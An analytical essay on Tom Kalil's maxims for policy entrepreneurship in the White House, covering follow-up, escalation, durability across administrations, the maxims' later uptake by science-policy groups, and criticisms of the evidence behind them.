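Sometimes a crisis determines when people have to act. When Ebola broke out during Obama's presidency, the administration had no money budgeted for it and planned to ask Congress for an emergency supplemental (extra funding outside the yearly budget). This was a policy window, a limited period when people can get changes adopted that they couldn't before.

Kalil already knew of a DARPA program that aimed to respond to a new disease much faster than vaccine developers could. Researchers would identify the antibodies that had protected a survivor of an infection, then build a synthetic strand of genetic material that encoded those antibodies. Kalil got some money for this approach added to the request. He thought it might help against Ebola, but he mainly wanted it funded because, if it worked, it would almost certainly help with later diseases.

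It helped that Kalil already knew about the program when the administration was preparing its request. Someone who starts looking for ideas only then will probably not find them before the request goes to Congress.

### Following up

"People never follow up" was one of the mottos on the whiteboard at OSTP, and Kalil described to Statecraft how this happens. Sometimes the White House meets with someone and assumes that work has begun, but that person runs into an obstacle and doesn't mention it. Other times an agency hears from the White House once, hears nothing more, and concludes that the matter isn't a priority. In both cases the staffer who called the meeting thinks everything is fine.

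To make follow-up more likely (maxim 6), Kalil leaves plenty of time at the end of a meeting to agree on the next step. According to the summaries by Brown and the University of Bristol reader, he asks people whether they think they can complete their part and when, emails them the date, and puts it in his own calendar. He also invites them to contact him if they have trouble. Asking about obstacles in advance makes it less embarrassing to admit to one later. If he hears nothing, which is the main sign that something has gone wrong, he asks whether they have made progress and if he can help.

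Follow-up matters just as much after a formal decision. Kalil came to think that the announcement of a policy came perhaps a third of the way through the work. Some agencies took an executive order seriously, while others did as little as they thought they could get away with. An agency that did little might be overwhelmed, lack people with the right skills, or have never liked the idea, and the right response depends on the reason. You can lend an expert to an agency that lacks one, but reminders won't do much for an agency with more orders than it can carry out.

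### Four ways to lose people

According to the Bristol reader's list, the essay warns against spending too long on reports, trying to do too many things at once, neglecting important work for urgent work, letting things drag on, and surprising people.

Kalil deliberately kept many projects going so that he could work on another when one got stuck. This doesn't contradict the warning about too many projects, because he had about 20 people, each with a handful of projects. For someone working alone, a sensible limit is probably the number of projects they can follow up on properly.

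People in the White House can easily neglect important work. A guest in Statecraft's interview about the Trump White House estimated that the chief of staff plans about ten days ahead. Setting a date makes an important task urgent and keeps it from dragging on. People who first hear about a plan in a meeting may oppose it simply because nobody consulted them beforehand.

### Going to someone's boss

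If you have followed up and tried to find the obstacle but still gotten nowhere, Kalil suggests meeting with the person's boss. Brown's response is "No – a thousand times no." She would go to her own boss, who may know what the problem is or suggest another way around it.

Brown and Kalil seem to have different workplaces in mind. Brown writes for researchers in fundraising offices, who are often junior and will soon need the same colleague's help again. Kalil dealt with agencies outside his own, in a system with a regular procedure for moving disputes upward. In national security, an issue can go from a working group to the deputy secretaries, then to the secretaries, and then to the president. Without that procedure, a disagreement between the secretaries of state and defense could block a decision indefinitely. People in the system expect to use the procedure, so moving a dispute up a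 level isn't necessarily an insult.

Brown is right when the person is just late or you don't know the cause. One possible cause she gives is an unwilling supervisor, and if you went to that supervisor, you would be complaining to the person holding up the work. Your own boss can also raise the matter with the other person's boss as an equal. MITRE gives similar advice even to White House staff, who have more power to go over people's heads than almost anyone.

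Kalil is right about going to someone's boss when only the boss can solve the problem. Late in an administration, his team would hear that one part of the government was going to focus on three things, and that anyone who wanted a fourth had to take it up with the White House chief of staff. Nobody lower down could have approved a fourth, however often Kalil reminded them. Even then, it is best to tell the person first and, if possible, go together, much as Rubin brought cabinet members who disagreed with him along to the President.

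### The Social and Behavioral Sciences Team

Maya Shankar's behavioral science team used many of these methods, and its history is also a test of the essay's advice to plan for a change of administration. The team began when Shankar sent Kalil an email with the subject line "Cass Sunstein says I should work for you." Sunstein, a legal scholar who had worked for Obama and is known for applying behavioral research to policy, had suggested that she write. Kalil looked her up, found that she had been a child violin prodigy and a Rhodes scholar, and decided to take a chance on her.

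She started with no money, but her 20 scientists began 60 collaborations that gave agencies help from specialists they might not have found or hired themselves. The White House was soon recruiting a second group of experts, according to Social Science Space's *White House Seeks Second Slate of Social Science Experts* (2015), and Obama's budget request mentioned the recruitment. Later that year he signed Executive Order 13707, which made the team official and, according to the Obama White House's *Maya Shankar*, made behavioral science a regular part of federal policymaking.

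Kalil's 2019 account of this story ends with the executive order, but he estimates that announcing a policy is only about a third of the way through the process. The 60 collaborations are also a measure of activity and don't show how many government programs improved as a result.

To test whether a policy will last, Kalil imagines that everyone affiliated with the administration leaves, and asks what happens the next day. He relies on two safeguards, a law and a group of civil servants who think the policy is a good idea and will continue it unless someone tells them to stop. Shankar's team had only an executive order. A law would have been safer but may not have been possible, because Congress was scrutinizing the social sciences at the time and considering cuts to their funding.

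The team seems to have stopped operating as a White House body after Obama left office in January 2017. Some of its work continued at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. An Office of Evaluation Sciences had developed there alongside the team, and it kept testing programs with other agencies. The work that lasted was based in an agency, as one would expect from Kalil's advice.

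The White House took up the subject again under Biden through a different body. OBSSR, the NIH's office for behavioral and social research, reports that its director helped lead a rechartered White House subcommittee on the social and behavioral sciences. In May 2024 the administration published a blueprint for using these sciences in policy, with 22 primary contributors from federal agencies, according to Social Science Space's *Biden Administration Releases Blueprint for Using Social and Behavioral Science in Policy* (2024).

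Two of Kalil's other initiatives did better. Agencies kept offering prizes because a law allowed it and some officials had learned how, and they kept funding nanotechnology because their own staff believed in it. Three cases are weak evidence, especially since neither prizes nor nanotechnology had many opponents, but they suggest that someone in Shankar's position should spend the last year of an administration finding permanent positions in agencies to carry on the work, even if that means starting fewer new projects.

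## How the essay was received and reused, and what critics say

### Readers of the essay itself

Most of the detailed public responses to the essay seem to come from people who work far from the White House, like Helen Brown and the University of Bristol reader. The Bristol reader had worked at the university for nearly 13 years and said they were still learning how to get things done there. They thought universities had something in common with the civil service in their structure and pace of change, and they found even the advice to plan for a change of administration "surprisingly applicable". They disliked the word "entrepreneur", which reminded them of a character in a British sitcom.

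Their verdict was "Nothing earth-shattering perhaps but good solid advice", which is probably right for someone in that job. Almost anyone can draft an email that they want someone else to send. But the post only lists what they took from the essay, without saying what happened when they tried it.

Political scientists were already studying policy entrepreneurs in the 1980s, so they had less need of the essay, though Michael Mintrom cites it in his work on the subject. Erica Goldman, whose article in Issues in Science and Technology quotes the essay, complains that the academic literature is largely descriptive and theoretical and stays within political science. Readers can act on Kalil's essay right away, but unlike the academic work, it doesn't try to compare policy entrepreneurs with one another.

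### The interview and the effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, seem to know Kalil mostly from his talks and interviews. Wiblin and Harris published an interview with him in April 2019. Their reading list includes the essay and two talks Kalil gave at the movement's conferences, one of them called "Policy Entrepreneurship for EAs".

The interview was also a recruiting tool. Wiblin opened it by inviting US citizens who wanted to work on AI policy to apply for free careers advice. 80,000 Hours says on the episode's page that it has helped dozens of people move into policy careers. That figure covers all of its coaching, so it doesn't show how many people changed careers because of Kalil.

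### What Kalil's circle built

The essay's ideas have been used most by science-policy groups and by people in progress studies, a movement that looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic progress. Goldman works at the Federation of American Scientists, which started the Day One Project before the 2020 election. The project runs multi-week online courses in which experts turn an idea into a policy memo. It then helps them choose which policy levers to use and encourages them to meet the officials who could act.

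The Day One Project had published more than 300 memos by the winter of 2024, by the federation's own count. Goldman says that some became policy and describes one. Lauren Shum, an engineer, wrote a memo in 2021 about small airplanes that burn leaded fuel and took it to the Environmental Protection Agency. In October 2023 the agency formally found that these emissions endanger public health. The finding makes regulation possible but doesn't itself remove any lead from fuel, and Goldman doesn't say whether the agency would have reached it without the memo. She quotes Kalil's essay to explain why such training is needed, but doesn't present the project as a product of the essay.

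In the fall of 2023, more than 100 people who had worked on policy changes, from organ donation to immigration, met to plan a Policy Entrepreneurship Network. They wanted to advise one another, make introductions and share what they had learned. Kumar Garg, Kalil's former deputy, who helps organize the network, says in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that it is partly meant to give members company, since "water on stone" projects, as his team called them, can go on for years without a visible win.

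The Institute for Progress, a think tank, began publishing Statecraft the same year, at Kalil's suggestion. In an early interview, Marina Nitze, a former chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, described how correcting a misreading of the Paperwork Reduction Act let the department talk to veterans much more freely about their experiences. Readers learn from her account which law to reread, a detail they couldn't get from a general maxim about asking why something isn't allowed.

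Renaissance Philanthropy's playbook is the closest thing to a second edition of the essay. It has sections on five of the twelve maxims: having an agenda, writing the necessary documents, finding allies, using the schedule and enlarging the toolbox. The other seven have no section, though follow-up appears in the description of "doers". Several of the seven, such as the advice on standing meetings, are about working inside a bureaucracy, whereas the playbook is for donors and outside experts.

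The playbook adds the policy readiness questions, two case studies and advice for donors, who can pay for fellowships in Congress, train experts, or fund interviews with departing officials. It also argues that a modest amount of time can make a substantial difference, especially when an idea won't provoke ideological opposition or entrenched interest groups. That is a large qualification, since many important ideas provoke such resistance.

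One of the case studies did involve an entrenched interest, a single contractor that had held the national organ transplant contract for decades. Greg Segal, who runs a nonprofit, and Jennifer Erickson, who had worked at OSTP, wanted to change how the US manages transplants. Segal's team gathered data showing that more than 28,000 usable organs went unrecovered each year. They began to emphasize kidneys because dialysis takes up about 1% of the federal budget. Within a year or two, a presidential order on kidney health included a directive on organ donation, and Congress later passed a law that let the government use several contractors. The case is better evidence that people outside the White House can use the method than most of Kalil's own stories are, although Erickson's contacts there presumably helped.

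Much of this activity traces back to a few people. Kalil runs Renaissance Philanthropy, where Garg also works, and writes a column for the Federation of American Scientists. The amount they have built is evidence that they are good at building coalitions, but weaker evidence about whether people who don't know them find the maxims useful.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs a fellowship program for people entering technology policy, says he sent Renaissance Philanthropy's writings to a technology entrepreneur who was considering public service. The entrepreneur didn't see why choosing an outcome and working backward from it needed a name. Three months after moving to Washington, he told Zwetsloot, "I get it." He had sat through many meetings with people who had a portfolio of topics but no outcome in mind.

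### The argument on LessWrong

The sharpest criticism of Kalil appeared in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, in response to a post about his 80,000 Hours interview. *A Key Power of the President is to Coordinate the Execution* describes how its author had thought of the President as a kind of chief executive who makes expert decisions, but after listening to Kalil saw the President more as someone who takes plans that others have already worked out and gets the country to carry them out. This seemed to the author a sensible use of the President's time, since he can give 15 minutes to each of many projects or spend a week becoming an expert on one.

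The author then asked what people worried about AI should do. Gaining influence in government within four to eight years looked more feasible to the author than before. But the author saw little point in approaching the White House soon, even for people who could get 15 minutes with the President, because they had no research projects that needed funding, no agreement for governments to sign, and no plan for the leading AI companies to carry out together.

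One commenter found this strange, arguing that the government could set up scholarships, a research institute or a committee. Another replied that people joke about forming a committee as a way to kill a proposal. Kalil would probably have sided with the second commenter, since he disliked reports that no agency had agreed to act on.

The author's claim that there was no plan is now out of date. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, Reason reported that November. Anthropic has circulated a draft in Congress that would let the government block a model if it could show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to an October 2026 report in The Next Web. These proposals specify who would have to act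 and what they would have to do.

Other commenters attacked the view of government behind the post. One accepted that the White House mostly coordinates other people, but thought it did this terribly, because coordination is itself a plan that somebody has to execute. The commenter argued that 15 minutes of presidential attention is enough only if everyone can keep doing roughly what they would have done anyway, under a shared label, and that a press conference and an executive order won't fix an agency that is doing the wrong thing.

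Some of Kalil's examples fit this description, such as the companies that made commitments to science education, but the Ebola funding doesn't. In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, a later podcast interview, Kalil said that when he took the DARPA program to the budget office on a Friday afternoon, the office told him that every agency consulted had opposed it. The office would include the money if he could get them all to agree by Monday. He and the program's manager, Dan Wattendorf, called each agency, were passed down to more technical staff, and persuaded them. He added that Wattendorf's program had funded Moderna to work on infectious disease, and that the company would otherwise have worked on cancer. The agencies' change of mind is a real answer to the commenter, though the claim about Moderna rests on Kalil's word.

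The commenter has a stronger case when an agency is bad at its job. The government's health insurance website was Obama's top domestic priority, but it failed at launch because the health department didn't know how to contract for a website. An announcement couldn't have fixed it. Kalil's colleagues recruited engineers from companies like Google and Amazon, who worked 18-hour days until the site ran properly. The playbook's other case study, about Nitze's work for veterans, is similar. She gives much of the credit to the secretary of veterans affairs, who used his authority over employees to tie their promotions and job security to customer service scores.

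Another objection was that Kalil seemed to count a lot of effort toward a goal as success, whether or not anyone reached it. His figures for prizes and nanotechnology do have this weakness. He has since cited an estimate that products using nanotechnology earned between $67 billion and $83 billion in 2022. This is closer to a measure of results, but it includes any sales companies would have made without the federal program. He also said he would have done some things differently, but didn't say which.

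The harshest commenter distrusted Kalil for sounding so positive, and worried that he had lost the ability to tell good projects from bad ones. This is mostly speculation about his character. A list of the ideas he turned down would be a better test of his judgment, but he hasn't published one. Hear This Idea asked him to make the case for the American government as an effective organization. He said he didn't want to sugarcoat it and would rather encourage people to get involved than complain.

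A friendlier commenter offered perhaps the most useful idea in the discussion, "coordination capital". A priest can marry people because everyone accepts that he can, and they might stop accepting it if he started declaring strange marriages. Similarly, companies join a president's effort partly because they expect others to join. If he organizes one badly and some drop out, fewer will join the next one. Kalil's thought experiment leaves out this risk, because the President in it will call anyone about any good idea. NetDay could have made companies less willing to join later efforts if the volunteers hadn't come.

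Kalil has answered part of this criticism, though not in reply to LessWrong. He agrees that most of the work comes after the announcement, and he warns in his magic laptop post against pushing a solution without enough evidence. He was also careful with a donor interested in the nerve disease ALS. He told her that gene editing and new drug delivery methods had put some treatments within reach that were impossible five or ten years earlier, but he did not tell her they would work. These cautions make the method more sensible, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

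### One successful insider

Nearly all the direct evidence for the maxims comes from Kalil, who remembers his own successes and chose which ones to tell. He acknowledges the role of luck, and told Wiblin and Harris that his career could easily have gone another way at several points and that he might never have worked for two presidents. He also says he pursued only some of the ideas people brought him, but he doesn't say what share he pursued or how many of those failed.

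Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the maxims made the difference. Other White House staff presumably also had agendas, found allies and set deadlines, and some of them failed. Mark Schneider and Paul Teske, two political scientists whom Goldman mentions, combined case studies with surveys to learn when policy entrepreneurs contribute to a change. Someone could study OSTP similarly by listing every idea Kalil's team pursued in one year and tracing what happened to each. Some of the records should exist, because OSTP's official emails fall under the Freedom of Information Act. Kalil says his emails would show how skeptical the health agencies were about the DARPA program.

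It is also hard to tell how much of Kalil's success came from his method and how much from his position at the White House. To start the BRAIN Initiative, he needed the heads of three agencies to agree, and all three did. He couldn't compel them, but they knew he worked for the president.

Kalil's years at Berkeley partly test whether his approach works outside the White House, because he had no president behind him there. He worked for the chancellor, and describes a university as a thousand entrepreneurs "united by a common concern for parking". He worked on a plan to assign 20 faculty positions to interdisciplinary fields instead of individual departments, and started a program that gave students small sums for their own projects. His approach therefore produced some results at Berkeley, on a smaller scale. But he has rarely had to ask for help without authority or resources behind him.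 The chancellor's office had faculty positions to give out, and in his later work in philanthropy he had access to donors.

Linda Hill and Allison Wigen wrote a Harvard Business School case study about Kalil's role at OSTP. Readers could use a study like this to check his memory against other people's, but it is about the same successful man, so it can't show how well his methods work for others.

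Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional is more useful for that purpose, because Ball worked at OSTP under Trump, with different colleagues and politics from Kalil's. He too found that most White House offices have no power to order anything and must rely on the President's backing or on solving other people's problems. He was a lead author of the AI Action Plan and had a first draft, not very different from the final version, within about two weeks. The hard part was getting every agency to approve the plan by the deadline. Ball advises finding productive people in each agency and making allies of them, learning what each agency wants, and settling the main points before anyone meets.

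This closely matches several of Kalil's maxims, which suggests they describe the job and not just Kalil's personality. But the support is weaker than it looks, because Ball had read similar essays by other people and may have picked up some of the same ideas from them. He also had an explicit order from the President, which Kalil often lacked. His story ends on the day of the launch, when the President signed the executive orders and everyone moved on, so it doesn't cover whether the agencies carried out the plan.

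### Whether people can learn it

Goldman writes that policy entrepreneurship is a set of skills that are "relatively easy to learn". She also quotes Kalil's comparison with riding a bicycle. The two claims are compatible, because most children learn to ride fairly quickly once they have a bicycle and some time to practice. But few people ever get to practice policy entrepreneurship in a job like Kalil's.

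Ball's experience fits this. He says that how to run an interagency meeting is not hard to summarize, yet his first one was a disaster until a more experienced colleague rescued it. By his fourth, a veteran was congratulating him. Garg has noticed that new fellows ask completely different questions after two months in government.

Kalil says he learned mostly by doing, especially on a presidential campaign, where he had to work out the most important things to tell a candidate in one or two pages. At OSTP he taught by having people shadow him. Before a meeting he told them what he wanted from it and who might resist, and on the walk back they discussed how it had gone. He could do this for the 20 people on his team but not for 500, so he is interested in mentoring networks and interviews. He also thinks a course would be worthwhile if someone first recorded detailed histories of successful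 policy entrepreneurs and looked for what they had in common. A course based only on successes would repeat the main flaw in the evidence, so it should also include some people who failed.

Some of what Kalil calls tacit knowledge has just never been written down, and a newcomer could learn it from a page of notes. He taught Garg that speechwriters don't want policy staff to edit their words but are grateful for a surprising fact. Garg worked out that the communications team cares about pictures, so he would show them a photograph of a giant wind turbine before he mentioned the policy. He used to quiz his own staff on what each White House office does and what it counts as a win.

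Judging when to push and when to wait is harder to teach, partly because people need opposite advice. Zwetsloot says some newcomers are so sure of their idea that they expect everyone to agree once they hear it, and he tells them to be patient and learn how the system works. Others wait for someone to give them a task, and could spend two years in Washington without changing anything. "Have an agenda" is excellent advice for the second group, but it may only make the first group, who already have one, more stubborn.

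In her own article, Goldman concludes that policy entrepreneurs need "decades of cultivation and scaffolding". Her main example is Julian Elliott, an Australian doctor who wanted medical guidelines to be updated as new research came out. He saw the need in Cambodia in the mid-2000s, published the idea with colleagues in 2014, and tried it on stroke and diabetes care before COVID-19 created a sudden demand for it. A course of a few weeks can usefully teach someone to write a good memo, but Elliott also needed expertise, colleagues and a trial that had already worked.

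Fellowships like Zwetsloot's could provide better evidence than anyone has now. Their organizers know who applied and who got in, so they could compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place and see five years later which of them had changed anything.
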